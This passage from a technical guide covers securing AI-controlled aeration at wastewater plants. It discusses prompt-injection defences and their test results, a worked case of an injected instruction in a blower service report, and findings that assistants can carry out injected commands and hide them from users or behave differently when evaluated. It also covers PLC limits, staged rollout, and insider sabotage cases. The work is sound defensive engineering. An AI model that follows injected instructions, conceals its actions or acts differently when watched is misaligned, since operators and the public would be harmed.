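| Warning, with outside text marked as such | 42% | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| Marked text and a filter | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Strict fixed checks on each command's contents | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Permissions limited to the user's task | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |
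| Task permissions, marked text and a filter | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

A list of allowed tools gives little protection because it doesn't restrict how the agent uses them. An agent that may change setpoints can choose a bad one. Task permissions are much narrower, allowing only the actions needed for the operator's request. If the operator asks for a summary, the agent may only read the document. If the operator asks for 1.8 mg/L in basin 2, the agent may write only that value to that basin. The larger model still proposed the attacker's command in 84% of runs under this rule, but the permission check blocked nearly all of those commands.

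The 8% that got through were 12 attacks, all on the same task of writing a pressure report. The agent had permission to write the report, and the injected text made it write a false one. No check on tools or values would catch this, and an operator who reads that the pressure is normal may fail to act on a real fault.

The filter's perfect score with the larger model calls for some caution because the attackers used a fixed set of texts that they did not adapt to the filter. Aljumaily and colleagues cite earlier research that defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, by designing attacks for each. The results for fixed checks are more likely to hold for other models because these checks don't depend on the model's judgement, but both models tested here are far weaker than those now on sale.

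Even a fixed check can be badly written. The researchers collected 33 working variants of the attacks, some of which just expressed the same command in an unusual form. A simple check on the contents would have let through 18 of them, a stricter check 6, and task permissions 1. The check should convert every command to one standard form before judging it, and refuse any it can't convert.

The checks also caught mistakes that no attack had caused. With no attack and no defence, the smaller model took an unauthorised action in 40% of runs. Task permissions reduced this to zero and raised the share of tasks the model completed.

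### Separating reading from acting

Another defence uses two models. One reads the untrusted document but has no tools and can return only a few fields, such as a number, a unit and a page. The other has tools but never receives the document's text. Aljumaily and colleagues describe a related design called CaMeL, which takes its plan only from the user's request. It completed 77% of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

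The separation fails if text passes across it. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested simulated robots directed by language models, an arrangement that a fleet of cleaning robots might use. Giving each robot its own call to the model made it harder for injected instructions to spread between robots, but the instructions could still spread through the robots' shared memory. A plant assistant that saves notes from one conversation to use in the next has a similar weakness.

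The value that crosses the barrier can also be wrong. If the document gives a false oxygen target, the reading model will pass it on in the right format. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design in which models can only propose items from a catalogue of ten security measures, and a fixed program decides which to activate. On the test network, the program never activated conflicting measures. Ten options may be enough for network defence, but an aeration basin needs a range of setpoints whose safety changes with the load.

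### What an approver needs to see

An approver can catch a command that is valid in form but wrong for the plant, but only if they see the exact command, because the assistant's own account may leave it out. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found in tests on four models that an assistant can carry out an injected instruction, return to the user's task and give a final answer with no trace of what it did. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn of the same danger in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, because users tend to see only the final response.

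The approval screen should take its contents from the program that will send the command. Nobody can sensibly approve a request as vague as "Apply the supplier's recommended settings", so the screen should show the plant, the basin, the current value, the new value, how long the change will last and which documents the assistant had read. The program should send exactly what the person approved, and the approval should expire after a few minutes.

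The approver also needs readings that did not come through the assistant. If the assistant proposes reducing the air supply and also reports that ammonia is low, one injected document can produce both the request and the evidence for it. The SCADA display is a better source, and a hand-held measurement is better still if someone may have falsified the display.

Human approval offers little protection when an assistant can make many requests. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who initially catches 90% of harmful requests. Even if the reviewer never tired, an attacker would have a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten such requests approved. In the simulation, a fully compromised model that kept submitting requests got a severe action approved in every run. Automatically refusing every request after the first in a session cut this to 17% of runs, and checking requests against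 task permissions before they reached the reviewer cut it to zero. These figures rest on assumptions about reviewers rather than observations of real ones, but the remedy is simple. Fixed checks should screen requests first so that people see few of them, and the number of requests an assistant can make should be limited.

### A service report at plant 12

Suppose an operator at plant 12 uploads a blower service report at 6:30 a.m. and asks the assistant for a summary. Someone has added an instruction to the report for the assistant to hold the oxygen setpoint at 1.0 mg/L for a week. The setpoint is currently 2.2 mg/L, and the morning peak is about to begin. Suppose also that training and filters fail, so the assistant tries to comply.

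The value is within the permitted range of 1.0 to 3.0, so a simple range check would accept it. The duration matters more than the value, because the aeration model would replace a single setpoint change within five minutes. To keep the basin short of air, the assistant would need permission to pause or override the aeration model, and the vendor has no good reason to grant that.

An assistant that reads only exported data has no tool to make the change, but it may still write in its summary that the supplier recommends 1.0 for a week. The operator should then check the page itself and call the supplier on a number already on file, not one printed in the report.

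If the assistant can draft changes, a check on the task's permissions should block any draft before anyone sees it, because the operator asked only for a summary. If the vendor left out that check, the approval screen would show a proposed change from 2.2 to 1.0 for a week. The operator would have reason to refuse it, having requested no change and seen ammonia rising in their own test.

With direct write access, no one approves the command. A task permission would again block it, because a summary doesn't require a write. But if the operator had asked the assistant to carry out the report's recommendations, the change would be part of the task, the value would be in range, and every check described here would let it through. Only limits that the PLC enforces on its own could still protect the basin. The vendor can avoid this by requiring the operator to type any new setpoint, so that a document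 can never supply the value. If operators find that too inconvenient, the drafting design suits them better than direct access.

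## Setting limits and testing before the AI takes control

A falsified ammonia reading, an altered model and a sentence hidden in a service report can all lead to the same bad command, such as an oxygen setpoint of 1.0 mg/L at the start of the morning peak. Nobody can rule out every cause in advance, but before the AI goes live, the operator and the vendor can limit the damage any single command could do.

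CISA, Australia's cyber agency and their partners published the fullest official guidance on this work, a set of joint principles, in December 2025. The principles are voluntary, so an operator that wants a vendor to follow them has to write the relevant parts into the contract.

### Whether the plant needs AI

CISA advises operators to check first whether an established technology would meet the need. In its example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the company sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and conditions such as few false alarms. Setting these in advance makes it harder to call a disappointing project a success later.

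For aeration, the established alternative to AI is a conventional controller that raises and lowers the oxygen setpoint as ammonia changes, like the one in the Henriksdal simulation. A fair test compares the AI with that controller using clean, calibrated probes. For a plant that spends €200,000 a year on electricity, the 5.4% saving from full-time AI control in France would be worth €10,800 a year, or about €6,300 if the AI ran only 58% of the time, as it did there. The saving has to cover the subscription, the gateway and the staff time for extra checks. A small plant may do better to spend the money on an instrument technician.

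The organisation needs to justify the language-model assistant separately. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from ASD's ACSC in Australia and its partners in four other countries, recommends AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and suggests considering whether the organisation could simplify or drop the task instead. An ordinary search function is enough if operators mostly want to find a page in a manual.

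### Listing the harmful outcomes

Security staff tend to start a risk assessment from the network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide written with four other US departments and agencies, recommends that plants also include the physical consequences. Zero trust means that no person or device gets access merely for being inside the network, because an intruder may already be there.

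The plant's engineers can apply that assumption to the AI by asking what a hostile model could do to the equipment and the water, and how quickly. The table lists some answers for the running example.

| Harmful outcome | Time to develop | Protection that does not depend on the model |
|---|---|---|
| A blower starts while a technician is working on it | Seconds | A local switch that cuts power to the motor |
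| A blower motor overheats from repeated starts | Minutes | A protection relay, and a minimum running time in the PLC |
| A lift station overflows | Minutes to hours | A float switch wired to the pump, and no write access for the AI |
| Ammonia passes into the river | Hours | A higher minimum setpoint during the day |
| Low oxygen causes bulking | Days to weeks | A minimum average setpoint over 24 hours |

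The safe state for an aeration basin is steady conventional control, because stopping all the blowers would deprive the bacteria of oxygen. Stopping a single blower still protects a technician working on it. A cleaning robot is usually safest when stationary.

### Limits outside the model

Dangers that develop within seconds need a hardwired interlock, because software may be too slow or compromised. Limits in the PLC's program can handle slower dangers. A limit inside the vendor's software catches accidental errors, but an attacker who replaces that software also removes the limit.

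The permitted range in the running example, 1.0 to 3.0 mg/L, would not stop a setpoint of 1.0 during the morning peak. A better minimum changes with the time of day, for example 1.8 mg/L from 5 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 1.0 mg/L at night. The PLC should switch between these minimums using its own clock, not the ammonia probe, since an attacker may have falsified the probe's readings.

A rate-of-change limit restricts how far the setpoint can move in one step. Because too little air does more harm than too much, the PLC can let the setpoint rise quickly but fall slowly. If $u_k$ is the AI's request at step $k$, $s_{k-1}$ the previous setpoint and $L_k$ the minimum at that time of day, the PLC could apply

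$$s_k = \min\bigl(\max(u_k,\; s_{k-1} - 0.1,\; L_k),\; s_{k-1} + 0.5,\; 3.0\bigr)$$

At night, lowering the setpoint from 2.2 to 1.0 in five-minute steps takes an hour, which gives staff time to notice. At 6:30 a.m., the same request would lower it only to 1.8, over 20 minutes.

An attacker could still hold the lowest permitted value day and night. Doing so would average about 1.57 mg/L, so requiring the 24-hour average to stay above 1.7 mg/L would prevent it. All these numbers are invented, and each plant has to work out its own, allowing for probe error.

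Tight limits cost money. On a quiet Sunday afternoon, 1.2 might be enough, but the PLC would still enforce 1.8, and the plant would lose part of the saving that justified the AI. Operators can start with tight limits and loosen them as they learn how the model behaves. They should treat any change to a limit as an engineering change. CISA's zero trust guide recommends a review by engineering, safety and operations staff, and a full backup immediately before and after the change.

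These limits depend on the controller's key switch and closed connections, because an intruder who can reprogram the PLC can remove them. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, suggests adding a check in front of the PLC that passes only messages with the expected structure and values. An attacker would then have to defeat two devices.

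### Falling back to conventional control

CISA's joint principles call for a failsafe that returns any AI-controlled process to traditional automation or manual operation. At French plants with AI, connections were down for about 13% of all hours, so running on the fallback is routine.

A PLC that holds the last setpoint can do harm. If the link fails at 3 a.m. with the setpoint at 1.0, the basin will still be short of air in the morning. Each AI setpoint should therefore expire. After 15 minutes without a valid new one, the PLC would return to a conventional schedule stored in its own memory, where the vendor's service can't change it. The PLC should also return to this schedule when the AI's performance falls below a threshold the operator chose beforehand.

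A selector switch on the control panel should trigger the same fallback, whatever state the network is in. NCSC also asks whether the plant has a clear, tested procedure for running manually. Every shift should practise it, including the night shift.

### Sending data out without a standing way in

CISA prefers designs that push data out of the plant, so that the AI system has no permanent access to the OT network. NCSC describes an arrangement in which the plant's historian copies its data one way to a second historian in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network between the plant and the outside. Other systems query only the copy.

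A data diode enforces one-way data flow in hardware, so no configuration mistake can open a return path. It does not check the data's accuracy, however, so false readings can still pass out through it.

A single diode pointing outward works well for an AI that only advises, but the model in the running example has to send a setpoint back every five minutes. Adding a second diode pointing inward would not solve this problem. NCSC uses the term "anti-pattern" for a pair of opposing diodes with software on the trusted side that processes whatever arrives. It also advises that analytics systems should have no direct control over OT. A cloud model that sets aeration levels departs from that advice, so the operator should record why it accepts the risk and which senior manager owns it.

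A plant can reduce the risk by running the model on a computer inside the plant and sending out only data, but the vendor then has to deliver and check updates at 40 sites. Alternatively, the plant's gateway can connect to the vendor's service every five minutes, fetch one short message and close the connection. This follows NCSC's rule that all connections should start from inside the OT network, and it leaves no open port for outsiders to find. The message would contain only the plant, basin, setpoint, time and expiry, and the gateway would reject anything else. An intruder in the vendor's service could still send a setpoint of 1.0, so the PLC needs its own limits.

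The setpoint message also needs a digital signature. Within a control network, CISA generally ranks signing above encryption, partly because an expired certificate can halt encrypted traffic. It recommends encryption on links that cross outside networks, such as a telephone company's, so messages on the path to the vendor should be both signed and encrypted. If a certificate on that path expires, the PLC falls back to its stored schedule and aeration of the basin continues.

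### Access for people

CISA's zero trust guide consists mostly of recommendations, but it requires plants to have some method of limiting and monitoring third-party access. It strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened computer in the DMZ that serves as the only entrance for remote users. Like any vendor gateway, the jump host should require a second login factor and limit the hours when vendors can connect. It should also record every session in which someone can change the system, and the plant should send those records out of the OT network immediately so that an intruder cannot erase them.

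The guide also advises against connecting the office's login system to the plant's. If the two share accounts, someone who steals an office administrator's password may be able to use it on the control network. Within a PLC, permissions can apply to individual tags, the named values that the controller reads and writes. The AI's account could have permission to write only the oxygen setpoint for each basin.

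Strict access rules can cause accidents if they keep an engineer out during an emergency. CISA calls emergency access non-negotiable and suggests short-lived, closely audited "break-glass" accounts that bypass the usual checks. NCSC adds that any attempt to use one should set off the security team's most serious alarm.

### Language models and safety decisions

The joint principles state that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. CISA's reasons are that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. Developers also build randomness into most language models' output, so the same alarm could produce different answers.

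Language models have improved considerably since December 2025, and they can notice problems that a float switch can't, such as foam and poor settling described in a week of operator notes. The advice still holds for decisions that have to be right every time, because a successful prompt injection can make even a capable model harm the plant, and engineers can't test every sentence it might read. A sensible compromise is to let the assistant raise extra alarms but never silence alarms, change limits or reset interlocks.

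ASD's ACSC warns that AI agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so an AI assistant's good behaviour on a test rig is weaker evidence of how it will behave in operation than the same result would be for a float switch.

### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

CISA advises operators to limit how much AI controls without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. At 30 seconds per decision, approving the fleet's 11,520 daily setpoints would take 96 hours of work a day, or 12 people on eight-hour shifts.

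Asking for approval once an hour would cut the work but slow the response. If a storm reached the plant five minutes after an approval, the basin would not get more air for another 55 minutes.

The joint principles allow for human intervention at thresholds or changes of state, which suits aeration better. The AI could move the setpoint freely between, for example, 1.8 and 2.4, and ask for approval to go outside that band. If nobody answered within ten minutes, the PLC would return to its conventional schedule. People would decide the few unusual cases and set the limits for the rest. This would keep them in practice, but it would not protect against a harmful setpoint inside the band.

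### What the contract should contain

An operator has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. The table's subjects come from CISA's joint principles, and the checks are suggestions for the running example.

| Subject | What the operator should get in writing | Check before live control |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI is embedded | Every AI feature, what it can read or change, and where its model runs | Compare the list with the traffic through the gateway |
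| Components | A component list for each release | Look up one recently announced flaw in it |
| Data use | Where the data goes, who can see it, and whether the vendor may train on it | Ask the vendor to export and then delete one test plant's data |
| Faults | Notice whenever the vendor finds signs that the AI can give bad advice or act wrongly | Hold a drill at a weekend |
| Switching off | The operator's right to disable AI features | Unplug the vendor's link and turn the switch |

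Fault notices should cover problems found at other customers, since all 40 plants use the same software. NCSC also recommends having the right to set minimum standards for updates, access control, monitoring and forensic records. It recommends knowing every device in the product, including hidden modems.

Payment terms can undermine the operator's right to switch off the AI. If the vendor earns a share of the energy savings, the contract should not charge the operator for hours when the AI was off. Otherwise, a manager may hesitate to switch it off when necessary. A small town may struggle to get such terms alone, but 40 municipalities buying together could insist on them.

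### A staged release

CISA recommends starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to realistic systems outside production that include real hardware. For aeration, that means a spare PLC connected to a simulated basin. The AI should enter a working plant only after enough testing on these systems. The criteria below are invented examples. The operator and vendor should agree on their own criteria before the first stage and not relax them after seeing the results.

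| Stage | Advance when | Roll back when |
|---|---|---|
| Test rig with a real PLC | The PLC refuses every forbidden command and falls back on time in every trial | Any protection fails; repair it and repeat all the trials |
| Shadow mode at five plants | After 30 days, including a storm, engineers have found no harmful setpoint | The model asks for a harmful setpoint or relies on a faulty reading unnoticed |
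| Approved recommendations at the same plants | After 30 days, staff have explained every rejection and caught planted errors | Staff approve a planted error, or ammonia rises after an approved change |
| Automatic control within narrow limits at the same plants | After 30 days, there has been no incident and every fallback drill has worked | A discharge limit is at risk, a command has no known source, or fallback fails |
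| Expansion to 15 plants, then 40 | The 15 plants meet the same criteria through a change of season | The same problem appears at two plants |

In shadow mode, the vendor runs the model on live data and records its outputs without acting on them. This is safe, but it can't show how the basin would have responded to those outputs. If the model outputs a setpoint of 1.2 while the PLC holds 2.0, the ammonia stays low and the lower setpoint looks harmless. Engineers have to run the recorded setpoints through a process simulation to estimate their effect.

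A planted error is a deliberately bad recommendation, such as 1.0 at the morning peak, that tests whether people are still reading what they approve. The PLC's limits should be on during the test, in case someone approves the recommendation.

The five plants should include some difficult ones, such as a plant with an old PLC, one with an unreliable cellular link and one that receives sudden loads from a factory. At every stage, someone has to watch signals such as ammonia, airflow and refused commands. The operator should have the final say on moving to the next stage, because the vendor has a commercial reason to hurry.

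A new model version makes part of the evidence out of date, so each new version should go back through the test rig and a shorter period in shadow mode, then reach a few plants before the rest. The gateways should enforce this order so that neither a careless engineer nor an intruder can update all 40 plants in one night.

### What 150 quiet plant-days can prove

Suppose the AI controls the five plants for 30 days without an incident, which makes 150 plant-days. If every plant-day carried the same independent probability $p$ of an incident, the chance of such a clean trial would be $(1-p)^{150}$. The highest rate that the trial leaves open at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

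$$(1-p)^{150} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/150} \approx \frac{3}{150} = 2\%$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude too much from a series of operations without a disaster. The rule works when there are more than about 30 cases.

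Across 40 plants, an incident rate of 2% per plant-day would mean 0.8 incidents a day, or about 24 a month. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial cannot show that. To bring the upper limit down to one incident a year across the fleet, the vendor would need 43,800 plant-days without an incident. That would take 24 years at five plants, or three years at all 40.

Even the 2% upper limit is optimistic, because the plant-days are not independent. The five plants run the same model, so a flaw in it could affect them all on the same day. If they always failed together, the trial would provide only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit would be about 10%. A 30-day trial in June also doesn't test the AI during snowmelt or when cold water slows the bacteria. Incidents could also have gone unnoticed, especially if the harm was slow to appear.

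The bound fails more fundamentally against an attacker, because the rule of three assumes that the days after the trial will resemble the days in it, and an attacker can choose a day that is different. Someone who steals the fleet credential during the trial has good reason to wait until it opens 40 plants instead of five. The probability of an attack could be zero on every day of the trial and close to one on the first stormy morning after the full release. A longer trial would not help, since the attacker could wait longer.

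Engineers can instead test what would happen if an attack succeeded. On the test rig, they replace the AI with a program that always sends the most harmful setpoint the PLC will accept. They simulate a storm and a probe that reads 0.5 too high, and run the test for as many days as staff might plausibly take to notice. If the simulated ammonia exceeds the discharge limit, the PLC's limits are too loose. The result is only as reliable as the simulation and assumes that nobody has reprogrammed the PLC, but it does not depend on when the attacker acts.

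## What a vendor should monitor during rollout

An attack during an installation is easy to miss because people already expect faults. In early 2000, a former engineer for the integrator Hunter Watertech attacked the sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, Australia, during such a period. The company had recently fitted 142 pumping stations with small controllers that communicated with a central computer by radio. Pumps stopped, ran continuously or locked up for no apparent reason, and on 26 March one station overflowed and released 800,000 litres of raw sewage.

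### How the Maroochy attack unfolded

In *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Abrams and Weiss reconstructed the events from the criminal case. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) adds dates from other public accounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December 1999 | Vitek Boden, Hunter Watertech's site supervisor on the project, resigns |
| January 2000 | The council turns down his job application; late in the month, faults rise far above their previous maximum of three or four a day |
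| Early February | After a full reinstallation fails to cure the faults, Hunter Watertech adds a program that logs radio traffic |
| 28–29 February | Boden reloads his laptop, including the program that configures the station controllers |
| 16 March | Engineers confirm that a person is causing the faults |
| 26 March | The Boomba Street station overflows |
| 23 April | An intruder disables alarms at four stations between about 7:30 and 9 p.m., and police stop Boden's car at about 10 |
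| October | The number of faults returns to normal |

Both studies report that Boden intruded at least 46 times between 28 February and 23 April, each time by driving around the area and sending commands by radio. Queensland Judgments, a database of the state's court decisions, lists 30 convictions, 27 of them for misusing a computer, and a two-year sentence. Abrams and Weiss write that the court rejected his appeal, but in May 2002 the court set aside six of the convictions and did not change the sentence. The convictions concern acts from about 28 February onward. Idaho National Laboratory also attributes the January faults to Boden, though some of them could have been ordinary problems with a new system.

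Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul* reports that the utility first blamed a neighbouring SCADA system or badly implemented software. This was a reasonable suspicion, because the system logged little beyond simple messages such as "pump running" and engineers couldn't see where a command had come from. Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of the utility's water and sewage systems, recalled that installation errors were the easier explanation at first. But after engineers reinstalled all the software, the stations' settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced by itself.

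The new log let Hunter Watertech's investigator identify the intruder's messages. They carried the address of pumping station 14, but he visited that station and found it working properly. He renumbered the real station as 3, so any further message from 14 had to be false. On 16 March he detected the false station sending messages and briefly blocked it. The intruder then shut him out of the network for a short time and came back as station 1.

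The overflow happened ten days later, when the engineers already knew they were under attack. They could recognise false commands but had no reliable way to stop them, because the stations accepted commands from any compatible radio that used a valid address. Technicians had to run the pumps by hand across the district and could not keep up.

The intruder knew the system better than the council's technicians were likely to, which suggested someone who had helped build it. Accounts of the arrest differ. Abrams and Weiss describe a chance traffic stop in their overview, but in their detailed account Boden was already under surveillance. Computerwoche reports that private investigators hired by the utility told police where he was. In the car, police found a laptop, a radio tuned to the utility's frequencies, and a controller set to the address the intruder had used that evening. Serial numbers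 tied the controller and radio to Hunter Watertech, and the laptop's start-up and shutdown times were consistent with the attacks in the investigator's log.

The incident cost the council A$176,000 and Hunter Watertech, the vendor, more than A$500,000. Monitoring is therefore in the vendor's own financial interest as well as a service to the customer.

### Why a rollout hides an attacker

Staff usually detect intruders by looking for departures from the plant's normal behaviour, but during a rollout nobody yet knows what normal is. Once the AI model starts adjusting the oxygen setpoint, the blowers follow a new daily pattern, so staff can no longer use last year's airflow records as a baseline.

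Maroochy had a rough baseline in its daily count of faults, and the jump in January was the best early sign of trouble. Installers expect more faults with new equipment, but they also expect the number to fall as they fix problems. If faults continue at the same rate after a clean reinstallation, the vendor should investigate whether a person is causing them.

If an attacker is already connected when the vendor starts recording a baseline, the vendor will record the attacker's traffic as normal. Before connecting anything, the vendor and operator should therefore compare the PLC program with a known-good copy, list every account and device, and find out who uses each outside connection. They need a second baseline once the AI controls the blowers, and should keep the first for comparison.

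More people have access to a plant during a rollout than at any other time. In the first month of the rollout, the plant might admit two engineers from the vendor, three technicians from the integrator, an electrician and someone to fit the cellular modem. Their work involves creating accounts and changing programs, so an intruder who does the same is hard to notice.

The vendor can make its own work predictable during rollout by having engineers open a work order before each change, keep to agreed hours, and leave the controls alone on certain days. An unannounced change then stands out even in a busy week. For urgent repairs, a phone call to the operator beforehand and a work order the same day should be enough, because people will soon stop following a rule that delays pump repairs.

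### Outsiders, employees and subcontractors

An outside attacker will try to look like part of the project. In August 2026, US agencies described scripts for Siemens controllers that were disguised as monitoring software. Such scripts are easier to hide in a plant where a vendor is installing real monitoring software. The vendor should give the operator a list of its programs and the computer each one runs on, so that the operator can treat the same program on any other computer as suspicious.

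NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA also advise plants to look for connections whose timing suggests a script instead of a person. An AI that writes a setpoint every five minutes fits that pattern, so the alarm rule needs an exception limited to the gateway's identity and its one permitted message type. If staff silence the whole rule because the AI keeps triggering it, the rule won't alert them to an attacker's script either.

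The vendor's employees can misuse their legitimate access. Rambler Gallo was the instrumentation and control technician for a contractor that ran the town water treatment plant in Discovery Bay, California. The plant served 15,000 residents. Local News Matters' *Technician whose actions threatened safety of Discovery Bay's water supply sentenced* (2024) reports that he admitted installing software on his own computer and his employer's network that gave him remote access to the plant. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he resigned, then connected to the plant in January 2021 and sent a command to uninstall software there. He pleaded guilty and received six months of home confinement (Water Education Foundation, *Man gets home confinement for cyber attack*).

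When an employee leaves, the vendor has to close their account on their last day, collect equipment by serial number, and search for remote-access programs the employee installed. Closing the account alone would not have stopped Boden, who used stolen equipment, and it might not have removed Gallo's software. Idaho National Laboratory identified three signs that staff could have noticed fairly easily before the Maroochy investigation began. Two of them were a missing radio and a missing controller, which a stock check might have found.

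Subcontractors are harder to supervise because the operator may not know who they are. Boden had never worked for the council he attacked. Abrams and Weiss found that the council's contract did not adequately cover the integrator's security duties. They recommend applying the same personnel rules to contractors as to employees, including screening and a procedure for departures. The rollout contract should require every firm to report a departure on the same day if the person had access to the plant.

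Two court cases don't show how common such sabotage is, and most unexplained changes will be honest mistakes. The Queensland Audit Office's *Security of critical water infrastructure* lists both malicious insiders and simple technical errors by staff as threats to water control systems. The vendor should monitor accounts, equipment and changes, and apply the same rules to everyone, including supervisors, since Boden was one. A manager who watches only the people who seem resentful will miss stolen credentials and honest errors, and may harass someone who has done nothing wrong.

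### Signals and first checks

The table applies to the 40 plants in the running example. Several of the suspicious changes, such as edits without a work order and connections from unexpected countries, come from the agencies' August advisory. The innocent explanations and first checks are suggestions.

| Signal | Normal pattern | Suspicious change | Innocent explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
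| Remote session | A named person connects during agreed hours under an open work order | No work order, an odd hour or an unexpected country | An urgent repair, or an engineer who is travelling | Call the person on a number already on file |
| Account or permission | The operator requested it | Nobody requested it, or a leaver's account becomes active | An installer made a test account and forgot it | Find out who created it, and from which computer |
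| Controller program | It matches the known-good copy | It differs, with no change planned | The integrator fixed a fault and did not file the new version | Compare the two programs and ask the integrator about each difference |
| Controller mode | The key switch is in the "run" position | The controller accepts program changes when no update is under way | A technician forgot to turn the key back | Send someone to the cabinet, and check the program before turning the key |
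| Model or configuration fingerprint | The hash matches the release approved for that plant | An unknown hash, or an old version | An update failed and the gateway restored the previous version | Calculate the hash on another computer and compare it with the release record |
| Setpoint command | It matches one model decision or one person's approval | No match, or a different value | The link dropped and part of the log arrived late | Compare the controller's record with the model log and the shift log |
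| Sensor readings | Two probes differ by their usual small amount | The gap widens, or one reading stops varying | Biofilm, or a recent calibration | Take a reading with a hand-held meter |
| Outbound traffic | Small, regular messages go to approved addresses | A new destination, or far more data than usual | A backlog of readings after an outage | Identify the sending device and program |
| Silent device | Short gaps, often at several sites on one mobile network | One device stays silent while its neighbours report | A power cut, or a damaged aerial | Ask the plant whether the equipment still responds locally |
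| Same change at several plants | It happens only during a planned release | Two plants change in the same way with no release | One integrator made the same repair at both | Pause releases and compare the times and accounts |

The first check should take minutes and should not depend on the suspect device, which an intruder may control.

Some signals matter more in combination. A forgotten test account or a brief gap in one plant's data is minor on its own. But if the account appears at 2 a.m. and the gap begins four minutes later, the vendor should treat the two as one event until someone explains them. Analysts can connect them only if both records reach the same place, which often doesn't happen when the integrator keeps the account list and the AI vendor keeps the readings.

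### Matching every command to a decision

The check on setpoint commands is specific to plants that use AI, and a program can do it automatically. The vendor compares what the model decided, what people entered and what the controller received. Suppose that on one day at plant 12, the model made 288 decisions, seven of which never arrived because the link was down. Operators entered two setpoints by hand, and the controller received 284 commands. The number left over is

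$$284 - (288 - 7) - 2 = 1$$

Someone has to explain that one command. An operator may have made a manual change and forgotten to record it, or an intruder may have sent the command.

Comparing totals will not reveal an intruder who blocks one of the AI's commands and sends another in its place, because the count stays the same. The program should therefore match commands individually, by serial number, the value the AI requested, and time. The PLC's limits may have changed the value before it was applied to the blowers, so the log should record both the requested and applied values.

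Many older PLCs keep no history of the commands they receive. A small recorder can log these commands from a copy of the network traffic without sending anything to the PLC.

A perfect match shows only that the command came from the approved model or an approved person. A poisoned model's low setpoints will all match its decisions, so the vendor needs the sensor checks and the ammonia results to detect that fault.

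### Separate identities and synchronised clocks

At his trial, Boden pointed to identical messages sent on the same day from addresses 000, 099 and 004. Prosecutors blamed him only for those from 004. Two engineers who had worked for Hunter Watertech testified that maintenance staff had produced the others, apparently while trying to repair the damage. The addresses didn't identify a person, so the court had to rely on the engineers' explanation.

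A plant with a shared "installer" login would have the same difficulty. The plant needs a separate named account for each person and each piece of software that can act on it. CISA recommends logging AI decisions under an identity distinct from ordinary user and machine accounts, with the time, inputs and outputs. At the 40 plants, the aeration model and the language-model assistant should have separate identities. If the assistant drafts a setpoint and an operator approves it, the record should name both. Otherwise investigators may blame the operator for a change that came from instructions injected into a document, or blame the AI for a change the operator typed.

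Investigators can compare records from different devices only if their clocks agree. If a program pairs each command with the nearest of the model's five-minute decisions, it will choose the right one only when the error $e$ between the two clocks satisfies

$$|e| < \frac{5}{2} = 2.5 \text{ minutes}$$

With a seven-minute error, the program would pair nearly every command with the wrong decision and raise false alarms all day. Serial numbers on the AI's commands avoid this, but logins and door alarms don't have them. A plant should set all its clocks from one trusted source and record times in a single time zone without daylight saving. It should also log every clock adjustment, because an intruder can change a clock's time to confuse the record.

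Even in the Boden case, the recorded times don't fully match. Abrams and Weiss report that the intrusions ended just after 9 p.m. on 23 April, but the configuration program on Boden's laptop last ran at 9:31. He may have used it again without sending a harmful command, or the laptop's clock may have been wrong.

### Storage that installers cannot alter

An installer with administrator rights can usually delete the log on the machine being installed. The machine should therefore send its records immediately to a separate store that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes or deletions. Neither the site's staff nor the installation team should have an account that can administer this store. The operator should receive a copy, because the vendor also has a reason to alter or delete records that might show its own mistakes.

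A chain of hashes makes later tampering visible. The store calculates a fingerprint $h_n$ for each new record $r_n$ from the record itself and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_n = H(r_n, h_{n-1})$$

where $H$ is the hash function. If somebody edits the record from Tuesday at 2 a.m., its fingerprint changes, and so does every one after it. An intruder who controls the whole store could recalculate the chain, so the vendor should send the latest fingerprint to the operator every day by a separate route. The operator needs to keep only one short line of text a day to be able to detect a rewritten history.

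The chain can't show whether a record was true when written, or reveal an event that nobody logged. Gateways should number their records and send a short message at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, so missing entries show up as a gap.

The logs should also cover cellular modems. The FBI and EPA advise owners to turn on modem logging and review the logs regularly. A month is too short a time to keep records. If a model trained on spring data runs until the following spring, the spring records should be kept at least until then.

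Good records also protect an innocent operator. According to Computerwoche, the environmental regulator was trying to prosecute the Maroochy utility when the utility disclosed that it suspected a hacker. Without the radio log, the utility would have had little evidence to support that claim.

### A reviewer from outside the installation team

At Maroochy, an employee of the installer led the technical investigation. Other experts agreed with him and the courts largely upheld the result, but his employer had an interest in the cause being sabotage rather than a fault in its product or installation. Installers also tend to assume that sessions are legitimate when they recognise a colleague's name in the log.

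The reviewer should therefore report to someone other than the project manager, who has a deadline to meet. A large vendor can draw the reviewer from its security department, while a small one can pay an outside firm, or the municipalities can share the cost. The reviewer needs to know enough about the plant to tell a routine pump test from an odd one, and should be able to stop a release without asking the installation team.

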